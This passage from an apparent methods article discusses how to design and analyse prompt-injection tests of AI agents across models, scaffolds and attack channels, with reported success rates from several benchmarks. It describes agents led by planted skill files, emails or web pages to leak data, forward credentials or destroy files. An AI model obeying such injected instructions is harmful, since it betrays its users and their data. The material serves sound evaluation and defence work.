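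HiBayES is Bayesian, so testers must state in advance which values they consider plausible. Luettgau and colleagues see this as an advantage, because readers can inspect and criticise the assumption. The developers of a rival toolkit, evalstats, kept to conventional methods, though they accept that Bayesian ones are better founded for small samples (*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, 2026).

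A hierarchical regression isn't worth fitting when the results are clear-cut enough to read from the raw table. Leong decided against one because in almost every cell, attacks had succeeded in either none or all of the 40 runs. Six of the nine models also came from one family, and Leong had picked all nine for their vulnerability, so they could not represent models in general.

### A disaster that shrinkage could hide

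Pulling unusual cells towards the pattern can hide a configuration that really is highly vulnerable. With the same settings as before, a cell in which 18 of 20 attacks succeed gets an estimate of 28%, well below its observed rate of 90%. An operator who saw only the estimates might deploy that configuration.

Advocates of hierarchical models can answer that a careful analyst would reject this fit. If the true rate were 28%, the chance of 18 or more successes in 20 attempts would be less than one in 50 million, so the analyst would find the problem in a routine comparison of the fitted rates with the data. The analyst could then replace the usual bell curve for the interactions with a heavier-tailed distribution, which allows for a few very large exceptions and shrinks them much less. Publishing the raw counts next to the estimates is another easy protection.

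This answer is convincing for a cell with 20 attempts, but less so for a cell with two attempts. If both attempts succeed, the formula estimates a rate of 8.5%, and two successes are too few to prove it wrong. For a cell with no attempts, the estimate is the pattern's prediction of 5%, even if the true rate is 90%. Hierarchical estimates are therefore more useful for deciding which cells to test again than for declaring a cell safe after few attempts.

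### The price of an interaction

Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a main effect. In a two-by-two design with N attempts, a main effect compares half the attempts with the other half. An interaction is the difference between two differences, each estimated from only half the data. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that this doubles the standard error. An interaction as large as a main effect therefore needs four times the sample, and an interaction half that size needs 16 times.

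If attacks succeed about 5% of the time, detecting a five-percentage-point main effect with 80% probability takes about 600 attempts in total. A five-point interaction takes about 2,400, and a 2.5-point interaction about 9,500. Sample sizes grow the same way in medical trials. In *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the number of patients needed rises from 664 to 2,656 and then to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15 standard deviations. The fourfold increase between a main effect and an interaction of the same size depends on defining the interaction as the full difference between two differences. *Most multifactor interventions have interactions* (2020) points out that other ways of coding the factors change both the size of the interaction and its standard error.

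These numbers apply to moderate interactions. Leong's 40 runs per cell gave only a 21% chance of telling a rate of 10% from zero, but were more than enough to tell 100% from zero. A tester looking for cells with very high attack rates therefore needs only a few attempts per cell, and the total work depends mainly on the number of cells.

### Designs that cover every pair

Five models, four scaffolds and ten attacks make 200 cells, so testing each cell 40 times takes 8,000 attempts. A covering design requires fewer attempts because it tests only some of the cells, chosen so that every model-scaffold, model-attack and scaffold-attack pair appears at least once. It needs at least 50 cells here, because there are 50 model-attack pairs and each cell contains only one of them.

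Fifty cells are also enough to test every pairing of model, scaffold and attack. A tester can number the models, scaffolds and attacks, add the model's number to the attack's number, divide by four, and use the remainder to choose the scaffold. But this design includes only 50 of the 200 triples, so if one triple is disastrous and equally likely to be any of the 200, the tester has a one-in-four chance of including it. For the 27-cell table, nine cells cover every pair, and they include the bad cell one time in three.

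Software engineers use covering designs because most bugs depend on very few conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) compared 329 error reports from a NASA data system with earlier studies of other software. Of 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, 97% involved flaws that testing every pair of settings could have found. In an early web browser and server, more than 70% of failures depended on one or two conditions. No failure in any of the systems required more than six conditions. A program with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ possible tests, but Kuhn and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs.

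Pairwise testing misses some faults even in ordinary software. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) put the share it can find at 50% to 97%, depending on the study. Applying the method to agents calls for caution for two more reasons. First, a bug normally appears every time the right conditions are present, whereas an attack may succeed only occasionally. If an attack's true success rate in a cell is 5%, 20 attempts have a 36% chance of all failing. Second, no comparable body of evidence shows how many conditions a typical agent failure depends on. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests image classifiers and other neural networks, notes that covering designs assume most failures involve few factors, and that they guarantee coverage without predicting how the factors combine.

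The guarantee also depends on what the tester counts as a factor, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) explains for systems that answer questions about images. Suppose the ten attacks combine five goals with two channels. If the tester treats goal and channel as separate factors, the minimum falls from 50 cells to 25. Every model is still tested with every goal and every channel, but 25 cells are too few to test every model against all ten attacks.

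Researchers have begun to use these ideas on language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues reordered the four options in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. They used six of the 24 possible orderings, chosen so that any three options appeared in every possible order. For some questions, at least half of the reorderings changed the model's answer. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after a change, measures coverage one dimension at a time. Its model coverage is the share of the intended models the tester has tried. A test can therefore reach 100% model coverage by running each model in a single scaffold, while missing most of the combinations where a bad cell could occur.

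For agents, covering designs are most useful when there are more than three factors. Four on-off settings, such as long-term memory or a content filter, would expand the table of 200 cells to 3,200. A design that covers every triple needs at least 200 of these cells, one for each combination of model, scaffold and attack. It probably doesn't need many more, because the tester can vary the settings from one cell to the next. The design would also include every pair of those three factors with each setting both on and off. It could still miss a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of model, scaffold, attack and setting.

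## How large the interactions are in published tests

Averages would describe every configuration well if models, scaffolds and attacks acted almost independently of one another. The evidence on whether they do is uneven, because the largest study that runs every model in every scaffold includes no attacks, and the studies with attacks are either small or test only some of the combinations.

### Sixty thousand answers without an attacker

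Gringras tested six models, in their February 2026 versions, on four safety benchmarks. These measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and whether a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The models answered the same questions in four set-ups. In direct use, the model answers the question with no scaffold. A ReAct scaffold lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer and the first copy may revise it. A map-reduce scaffold splits the question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call of the model (a "worker"), and combines the results in a final call.

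The analysis covers 60,112 answers. Only the sycophancy results for Gemini 3 Pro are missing, because an older model had answered by mistake. Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe in direct use, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. ReAct and the critic both count as equivalent to direct use within the margin of two percentage points. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6%, a loss of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

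The scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance in the answers, and the benchmark explains 15.1%. These shares look small partly because more than three-quarters of the variance lies between answers in the same cell, where chance and the difficulty of individual questions both play a part. Multiplying each share by the total variance (about 0.74 × 0.26) and taking the square root turns it back into percentage points:

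| Source of variation | Share of variance | Typical effect on a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% | 17 pp |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% | 6 pp |
| Model | 1.5% | 5 pp |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% | 5 pp |
| Model × scaffold × benchmark | about 0.8% | 4 pp |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% | 3 pp |
| Scaffold | 0.5% | 3 pp |

Averaged over models and benchmarks, a scaffold typically shifts the rate of safe answers by about three percentage points. For a particular model on a particular benchmark, the three interactions that involve the scaffold typically raise or lower that rate by another seven points. The average effect therefore typically accounts for less than half of what a scaffold does in a given cell.

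### Gains and losses that cancel

The critic scaffold looks harmless on average partly because its effects on different benchmarks have opposite signs. The table shows the change in the rate of safe answers, compared with direct use on the same questions:

| Scaffold | Bias | Truthfulness | Sycophancy | Refusals | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.2 pp | +0.6 pp | +0.3 pp | −5.2 pp | −0.8 pp |
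| Critic | −7.6 pp | +4.1 pp | +2.1 pp | −0.5 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Map-reduce | −8.3 pp | −19.3 pp | +0.2 pp | +6.7 pp | −7.3 pp |

ReAct and the critic both pass the equivalence test on average, but only four of these 12 separate comparisons pass it: ReAct on bias, truthfulness and sycophancy, and the critic on refusals.

The critic lowers accuracy on the bias benchmark mostly by making the model too cautious. Some questions come with a passage that gives the answer, and for the others the right answer is that nobody can tell. With the critic, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the first kind and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the second. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only how insistent the instructions to look for bias were. The most insistent version lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 22.0 for Mistral Large 2.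 Two scaffolds with the same structure can therefore have very different effects, and the size of the difference depends on the model.

Map-reduce appears to leave sycophancy unchanged, but only because large changes in individual models cancel out:

| Model | Resisted the user's opinion, direct use | Resisted, map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 pp |
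| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 pp |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 pp |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 pp |

The changes for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 differ by 35.6 points. With about 500 answers in each cell, that is roughly nine standard errors, so it is not chance. The ranking also changes. A buyer who relied on the direct-use results would pick Opus 4.6, but it does worse than both GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 in map-reduce.

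One possible reason is that the models carry the user's politics, values or opinions over into their sub-questions. Opus 4.6 did this for 50% of the items and Llama 4 for 26%, and both gave in to the user more often on those items. Gringras found this pattern in an exploratory analysis and does not claim that it is the cause. DeepSeek V3.2 carried such details over even more often (58%) but lost only 4.2 points.

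### The missing answer options

Much of the average loss from map-reduce occurs because the scaffold tends to drop the answer options when it splits up the bias and truthfulness questions, which are multiple choice. Gringras traced the calls for three of the models and found answer options in 75 of the 150 questions that went into the splitting step, but in only eight of the 423 sub-questions that came out. The workers were therefore answering open questions, and the final call, which did see the options, had to fit their answers to one of them.

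To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to every worker and reran 200 bias and truthfulness questions on five models:

| Model | Safe answers, direct use | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
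| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or 60%. This also shrank the interaction between model and scaffold. The models' losses ranged from 7.5 to 30.5 percentage points before the options were restored and from 1.5 to 10.5 afterwards. Part of the interaction was therefore due to a single flaw in map-reduce that hurt some models much more than others.

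The restored version also told the workers to consider the options, so the extra instruction may account for some of the recovery. However, a small comparison with a commercial framework also suggests that dropping the options lowers scores. In LangChain's version of map-reduce, the workers see the original question too. On 50 bias questions, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell four points with LangChain's version and 28 points with the version that drops the options.

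The form of the question can also change which model scores best. Gringras tested 70 sycophancy items in multiple-choice and open-ended form, pooling results from direct use and from a scaffold that shows every worker the whole question. GPT-5.2 resisted the user more often than Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice items (57% against 42%) but less often on the open-ended ones (60% against 75%). Scoring also differed, with a program reading the multiple-choice answers and a language model judging the open-ended ones. An apparent interaction between models and scaffolds may therefore be partly an interaction between models and ways of measuring.

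### From benchmark questions to attacks

None of these benchmarks includes an attacker. The model reads no planted hostile text and has no email account or files to misuse. The ReAct scaffold has only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, and the model used a tool in about a quarter of the runs with usable records. This scaffold is very different from one that can open an untrusted web page and then send money. Gringras warns that the near-zero average effect of ReAct may not carry over to scaffolds that retrieve outside material.

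The results show that a scaffold can pass a strict equivalence test on average and still have large effects in both directions, but they don't measure how large those effects would be for attack success rates. Even for ordinary safety questions, six models are too few to determine how reliable a model's average is. The generalizability coefficient G, calculated for the five models with complete data, is 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

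Gringras discloses that Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote most of the testing software, which is a conflict of interest. With Opus 4.6 excluded, the average loss caused by map-reduce falls to 5.6 points, but the differences in how models respond to scaffolds are still far larger than chance would explain.

### Five models and three ways in

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test of whether models and attack channels interact, using personal assistants that run on a user's own computer. It has 120 cases, eight for each combination of five professional settings and three channels. The hostile text arrives in a skill file (a set of instructions that the agent treats as its operating procedure), in an email from an apparent colleague, or on a web page. An attack succeeds if the agent fully completes the harmful action. The researchers ran each case three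 times and took the majority result.

All five models ran in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ran in two others, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The attack success rates were:

| Model and scaffold | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
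| DeepSeek V3, OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

Within OpenClaw, the models rank in the same order on every channel, and the channels rank in the same order for every model. The additive formula, which uses only each model's average and each channel's average, reproduces all 15 OpenClaw cells to within 4.2 percentage points. That is smaller than the standard error of a single cell's rate, which is five to eight points with 40 cases per cell. This is some of the best published support for reporting averages, because a reader could closely reconstruct the whole grid from eight of them.

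But each of the three channels averages over several kinds of harm, and a breakdown by harm shows more interaction. Attacks to obtain confidential data succeeded 65% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 93% against GPT-5.1, a gap of 28 points. Attacks to make the agent forward credentials or destroy files never succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded at least 60% of the time against GPT-5.1. The benchmark has only 15 cases for each of these two harms, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. Even at that rate, the gap would be wider than it is for confidential data.

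### Seventy-two cases or 120

The same benchmark's comparison of scaffolds is much weaker. Wei and colleagues conclude that the scaffold alone moved Sonnet 4.6's overall rate by 8.6 points, from 40.0% in OpenClaw to 48.6% in Nanobot, and changed which channel was most dangerous.

The reported total of 2,520 runs implies 120 cases in every configuration, or 40 per channel. But 40 cases can't produce a rate of 33.3% or 58.3%, because each case changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. All the Nanobot and NemoClaw rates fit 24 cases per channel exactly. The overall comparison is then 48 successes in 120 cases against 35 in 72. The standard error of the difference is 7.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +23 points, and chance could easily explain the gap.

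The evidence that the most dangerous channel differs between agents is no stronger. In Nanobot, 15 of 24 attacks through email succeeded, compared with 12 of 24 through skill files. In OpenClaw, skill files were the more dangerous channel, with 22 of 40 attacks succeeding, compared with 18 of 40 through email. The estimated interaction is 22.5 percentage points, but its standard error is about 18 points.

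The Nanobot tests had only 24 cases per channel, which is what three of the five professional settings would provide. If the tests left out two settings, that could explain part of the gap, because attacks succeeded far more often in the setting where the agent ran computer infrastructure than in the one where it did legal work. Sonnet 4.6 is the only model tested in more than one scaffold, so even a precise estimate would not show whether another model responds to Nanobot in the same way.

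### Two coding agents and two models

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, come closer to a crossed design. Their 155 cases start from harmless requests to coding agents. The attack sits in a skill, which here can include scripts and data as well as instructions, or in the files around it. A separate program for each case checks what the agent did. The nine configurations include two command-line agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each running the same two Chinese models:

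| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 33.5% | 16.8 pp |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 34.2% | −0.6 pp |

Only these four configurations are fully crossed. Choosing Codex over Claude Code raised the attack success rate by 17 points for GLM-5.1 and made almost no difference for MiniMax-M2.7. The interaction is 17.4 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 33 if the cases were independent. There is probably some interaction, but it could be trivial or very large.

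The other five configurations did not cross models with scaffolds, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. Attacks succeeded 15.5% of the time against Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and 41.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 in Codex, but neither model ran in the other's scaffold. Changing the scaffold accounted for 17 points with GLM-5.1, so it is unclear how much of this 26-point gap is due to the models.

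The interaction might instead arise because one model gets stuck more often. MiniMax-M2.7 completed about a fifth of the ordinary tasks and GLM-5.1 more than a third, and a model that often gets stuck may not reach the point where a more trusting scaffold would do harm. But Jin and colleagues also found that the two agents failed in different ways, which would fit a real scaffold effect. In a sample of successful attacks, Codex more often went wrong early, by accepting a bad instruction as part of the job, and Claude Code more often went wrong later, while carrying out the work.

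The same four configurations give a rough look at a three-way interaction, because the benchmark divides its cases into six kinds of risk. The table gives the increase in the attack success rate from using Codex instead of Claude Code:

| Kind of risk | Cases | GLM-5.1 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting misleading material | 25 | +32 pp | +8 pp | 24 pp |
| Exceeding its authority | 25 | +20 pp | −16 pp | 36 pp |
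| Running compromised tools | 26 | +8 pp | +4 pp | 4 pp |
| Producing corrupted outputs | 27 | +11 pp | −15 pp | 26 pp |
| Leaving unsafe changes behind | 26 | +27 pp | +19 pp | 8 pp |
| Relying on poisoned sources | 26 | +4 pp | −4 pp | 8 pp |

If there were no three-way interaction, the last column would differ between rows only by chance. Its six figures range from 4 to 36 points, which is no more variation than chance would produce, since each figure combines four rates from about 25 cases each and has a standard error of 15 to 20 points. The figures are equally compatible with no three-way interaction and with one of ten points or more.

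Neither of the other studies that vary the software fills this gap. Chen and colleagues compared scaffolds across several kinds of work but tested only one model, and Leong's crossed design included only one kind of attack.

### One setting on three surfaces

The largest interactions in published attack tests come from changing a single setting. Anthropic tested its models in July 2026 on three "surfaces": writing code, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web. Most of the models ran both with and without extended thinking. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without added safeguards:

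| Model | Thinking | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | on | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | off | 0.41% | 0.39% | 4.30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | on | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | off | 0.29% | 6.04% | 1.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | on | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | on | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

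With thinking on, Opus 4.8's attack success rate was ten points lower in coding and nearly 14 points higher in the browser. The setting is one of the most important choices an operator of this model can make, but the average over the three surfaces rose by only 1.4 points, from 13.8% without thinking to 15.2% with it. The number of scenarios with a successful attack fell from 38 to 23 out of 40 in coding and rose from 60 to 81 out of 129 in the browser. Both changes are too large to be explained by chance.

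The effect of thinking also depends on the model. For Opus 4.8, the effect was 24 percentage points higher in the browser than in coding. For Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the difference was less than one point. This is a three-way interaction between model, thinking setting and surface. Part of it reflects the models' different baseline rates, since a rate of 0.41% cannot fall by ten points, but the interaction remains when measured in odds. For Opus 4.8, thinking more than halved the odds of a successful attack in coding and doubled them in the browser. For Opus 5, it slightly raised the odds in coding and slightly lowered them in the browser.

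Mythos 5 shows even more clearly that a model's results on one surface can be a poor guide to its results on another. In coding, it was slightly more robust than Opus 5 and about 16 times as robust as Opus 4.8. In the browser, attacks succeeded against it 29.7% of the time, eight times as often as against Opus 5 and almost as often as against Opus 4.8. Choosing Mythos 5 for its coding results and then using it to browse the web without safeguards would have been a serious mistake.

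### What differs between the surfaces

Several things changed together from one surface to another in these tests. In coding, the attacker was Shade, which was trained against earlier models and had 200 attempts per scenario. In computer use, Shade trained directly on the 14 test scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. In the browser, the attackers were professional human testers, who had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and the models ran in the scaffold of Anthropic's Claude Cowork product. The rise from 0.45% to 29.7% for Mythos 5 could therefore come from the web pages, the scaffold, the human attackers or the choice of scenarios.

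Attackers broke 20% of the coding scenarios against Mythos 5 within 200 attempts, and 55% of the browser scenarios within ten. The number of attempts is the only difference between the two tests that cannot explain the higher browser rate, because attackers had more chances to break each coding scenario.

With thinking on, the attack rate was three times as high in the browser as in coding for Sonnet 5, about seven times as high for Opus 5, and 66 times as high for Mythos 5. All the models faced the same conditions within each surface, so if the browser test were simply harder, it should have raised every model's rate by a similar factor. The interaction is real for these combinations of test conditions, but the tests don't show which condition produced it. The attacker alone could be enough, since changing the attacker in Anthropic's September tests reversed the order of Opus 5 and Fable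 5.1 on the same coding scenarios.

### Safeguards that level the differences

Safeguards can make the interactions much smaller. Claude Cowork has an "auto mode" that checks incoming material for injected instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, the browser rates fell to between 0% and 0.08% for every model, with and without thinking. The 0.08% is one success in 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8. The choice of model and setting changed the browser rate by up to 31 percentage points without safeguards, but by less than 0.1 points with auto mode. The number of broken scenarios for Mythos 5 fell from 71 to zero. Anthropic says that Cowork never runs entirely without safeguards, so the 29.7% describes the bare model in that scaffold, not the product customers use.

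Not every safeguard has this effect. In coding, the checks on incoming material ("probes") cut the rate for Opus 4.8 with thinking by 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%. For Mythos 5 they cut it only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11, probably by chance. An average of the two reductions would describe neither model well. In computer use, the same kind of check removed less than a third of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 with thinking.

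The evidence for levelling is also limited. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but up to about 3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable within ten attempts. When every rate is close to zero, interactions measured in percentage points must be too, even if the models would respond differently to an attack that got past the safeguard.

### An experiment that would settle the size

Published attack tests barely measure the three-way interaction between model, scaffold and attack. Gringras collected enough data to estimate a three-way interaction but tested no attacks. Jin and colleagues tested attacks on a small crossed grid, but with too few cases in each cell to estimate the interaction. Anthropic recorded thousands of attempts, but the scaffold, attacker and scenarios all change together, so their effects can't be separated.

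A better experiment would run four models in each of four scaffolds against ten attacks, for a total of 160 cells. The attacks should cover several channels and goals, and at least some should be strong enough to keep the rates well above zero. The agents should have the same job and data access in every scaffold, so that one scaffold doesn't look safer merely because it can't open the file the attacker wants. Testers should use the same scenarios in every cell, so that an unusually easy one affects all the configurations. They should also record how often each configuration completes its ordinary work, so that they don't mistake an incapable agent for a resistant one.

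Running 100 attempts in each cell would take 16,000 attempts in total. If about 10% of attacks succeed, the rate in each cell has a standard error of three percentage points. A cell with a 90% rate would be obvious, but a small interaction in any one cell would be too imprecise to measure. The table contains 81 independent three-way terms (3 × 3 × 9), and testing them together would give an 80% chance of detecting three-way interactions with a typical size of two points, half that in the benchmark data without attacks. This calculation assumes independent attempts, so the experiment would need to be larger if results cluster by scenario.

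Fixed attacks would not be enough, because an attacker can adapt to the configuration in use. In a second stage, testers could spend the same effort developing a new attack against each of the 16 configurations, then run every attack on all 16. A single scale of robustness describes the systems well if attacks that beat the most robust configuration also beat the others. But if each attack works mainly on the configuration it was built for, the interactions are large, and results from one configuration would not reliably predict results from another. At 100 attempts for each of the 256 pairings, this stage would take another 25,600 attempts, not counting the search for the attacks. The two stages together would take about 15% as many attempts as participants made in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

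Testers should decide in advance what counts as a small interaction. They might call interactions negligible if the typical three-way term is below two percentage points and no cell is more than five points above the rate its pairs predict. If the results met that standard, testers could cover every pair and skip most of the triples. One cell near 90%, with similar cells near 10%, would rule out that shortcut if it stayed near 90% on a second test.

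## Whether a bad cell is a real weakness or a statistical accident

The worst cell in a large table needs a second test because its attack rate may be high partly by chance. The highest of many measured rates usually overstates the true rate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and the "winner" here is the worst cell.

### Two hundred identical cells

Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts in each of 200 cells, and the true attack success rate is 5% in all of them. Any one cell has a 1.6% chance of four or more successes, which is an observed rate of at least 20%. But the chance that at least one of the 200 cells reaches that rate is 96% (1 − 0.984²⁰⁰).

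| Highest measured rate in the table | Chance |
|---|---|
| 20% or more | 96% |
| 25% or more | 40% |
| 30% or more | 6% |

The highest measured rate averages 22%, more than four times the true rate. About three cells will have measured rates of 20% or more, and if two of them happen to involve the same model, they will look like a pattern.

Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the bias is greatest when many candidates are nearly tied. If one cell has a true rate of 90% and the rest are at 5%, that cell has the highest measured rate because it really is worse, and its measured rate is hardly biased.

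Moderately bad cells are harder to find. If one cell has a true rate of 20% and the other 199 are at 5%, the bad cell's measured rate is higher than all the others only 30% of the time.

### Cells that look safe by chance

In the table of identical cells, about 72 of the 200 will show no successes at all, although attacks succeed 5% of the time in every one. With no successes in n attempts, the highest true rate that is still plausible (the one-sided 95% bound) is

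**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If none of 20 attempts in a cell succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 14%. A tester needs about 300 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 1%. The 14% applies to a cell chosen in advance. To be 95% sure about all the table's cells with no successes at once, the tester would have to allow for rates of up to 34%.

Choosing the best-looking option also creates a bias. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) shows that in league tables, estimates at the top tend to be too high and those at the bottom too low. Suppose the 200 cells are 20 configurations tested against ten attacks. A buyer who picks the configuration with the lowest average will see a rate of about 2.4%, less than half the true 5%. So the same table can make one of two equally vulnerable configurations look dangerous and the other safe.

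### Measuring the worst cell on new data

The simplest remedy is to use different data for choosing a cell and for estimating its rate. The tester splits each cell's attempts in half, finds the worst cell in the first half, and reports that cell's rate in the second half. In the example, each half has only ten attempts per cell, so the worst cell in the first half will have a rate of at least 30% nine times out of ten. The same cell will average 5% in the second half.

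The estimate is now unbiased, but it comes from ten attempts, and the choice of cell is less reliable. The cell with a true rate of 20% has the highest observed rate, with no ties, only 12% of the time on half the data, compared with 30% on all of it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes bias in the chosen option's estimate, which splitting the data removes, from regret, which splitting increases. Regret is the loss from not choosing the best option.

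The tester can avoid this trade-off by using all the data to choose suspicious cells and then running new attempts on them. If three cells show rates of 20% or more, running 200 new attempts on each adds 600 to the original 4,000. In the new attempts, a cell with a true rate of 5% will usually measure between 2% and 8%, and one with a true rate of 20% between 14% and 26%, so the tester can tell them apart.

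The new attempts should use new scenarios. If a cell's high rate comes from two unusually easy scenarios, more attempts on those scenarios will reproduce the high rate without showing whether the weakness extends to others. For the same reason, a tester who splits existing data should keep all attempts on a given scenario in the same half.

### Intervals that allow for the search

When new data are too expensive, the tester can widen the margins of error. An ordinary 95% interval misses the true rate about one time in 20, so a table of 200 cells will contain several intervals that miss, and the worst cell's interval is especially likely to be one of them. Four successes in 20 attempts give an ordinary interval of 5.7% to 44%, which excludes the true rate of 5%.

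Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all of them are right 95% of the time. The simplest way to get them is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% error equally among the cells. With 200 cells, each interval may be wrong only 0.025% of the time, so the tester uses 99.975% intervals. For four successes in 20 attempts, the interval now runs from 1.3% to 63%. The interval excludes 5% only if at least seven of the 20 attempts succeed.

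The correction makes little difference when a cell is very bad. With 18 successful attacks in 20 attempts, the lower limit is still 49%, so chance cannot plausibly explain the result. The correction also works when errors in different cells are related, as they will be if every cell uses the same scenarios, but it does not account for related attempts within a cell.

Bonferroni gives wider intervals than necessary when most of the cells could not plausibly be the worst. Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction concentrates the permitted error on the serious candidates. If only three of 200 cells are serious candidates, it corrects for roughly three cells. If one cell's attack rate is far above all the others, the corrected interval is almost the same as the ordinary one. In the table of identical cells, every cell is a serious candidate, so the method offers little advantage over Bonferroni.

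### Correcting the estimate itself

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, correct the estimate as well as the interval. One of their methods takes the choice of winner as given and asks what true rate would make the observed result equally likely to be too high or too low. For a worst cell measured at 20%, the condition is

**chance of measuring more than 20%, given that the cell beat the runner-up = 1/2**

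Suppose each cell has about 180 attempts and a standard error of three percentage points. Assuming independent errors that follow a bell curve, the corrected estimate depends on how far behind the runner-up is:

| Measured rate of the runner-up | Corrected estimate for the worst cell |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20.0% |
| 17% | 19.1% |
| 19% | 14.5% |

The worst cell's estimated attack rate needs no correction when it is far above the next highest. When the gap is only one point, the cell probably ranks worst by luck, and the correction lowers its estimate by more than a quarter.

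This method reduces precision. When Andrews and colleagues applied it to American neighbourhoods chosen for how well poor children raised there do as adults, the average interval widened from 1.1 percentile points to 21.5. They therefore recommend a hybrid for most purposes, which combines the correction with simultaneous intervals and gave an average width of 3.6 points.

Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh (2024) extend these methods to cover several winners at once, which suits a tester who publishes a list of the ten worst cells. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, extend them by adding some randomness to the choice of winners in return for shorter intervals. They suggest using the method for top-ranked models on leaderboards.

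These corrections all differ from the shrinkage in hierarchical models, which pulls every cell towards a general pattern. Andrews and colleagues warn that the common form of shrinkage assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, and does not fully remove the winner's curse when they don't. A table with one disastrous cell is such a case. But their own methods assume that the errors in each estimate are roughly bell-shaped, which fits poorly for a cell with one success in 20 attempts. For small cells, exact Bonferroni intervals and new attempts are safer.

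### A real effect that did not travel

The main example in *Inference on Winners* shows that a result can survive correction for chance and still mislead. JOBSTART tested job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites. The effects on earnings were small and uncertain at every site except San Jose, where trainees earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The government then tried the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135.

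Selection alone could not explain the programme's failure elsewhere, though the pattern looks like a winner's curse. In simulations based on the trial, the ordinary estimate for the best site was too high about 85% of the time, and its 95% interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time. But when Andrews and colleagues applied their corrections to the actual data, the San Jose estimate hardly changed. The programme had also done well in a separate trial there, and Andrews and colleagues suggest that its connections with local employers may have mattered.

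The effect in San Jose was probably real, but the programme's design was not enough to reproduce it elsewhere. A cell's attack rate in a security test may also fail to reproduce, because it may depend on something other than the model, scaffold and attack listed in the cell's label.

### An attacker that stopped after one message

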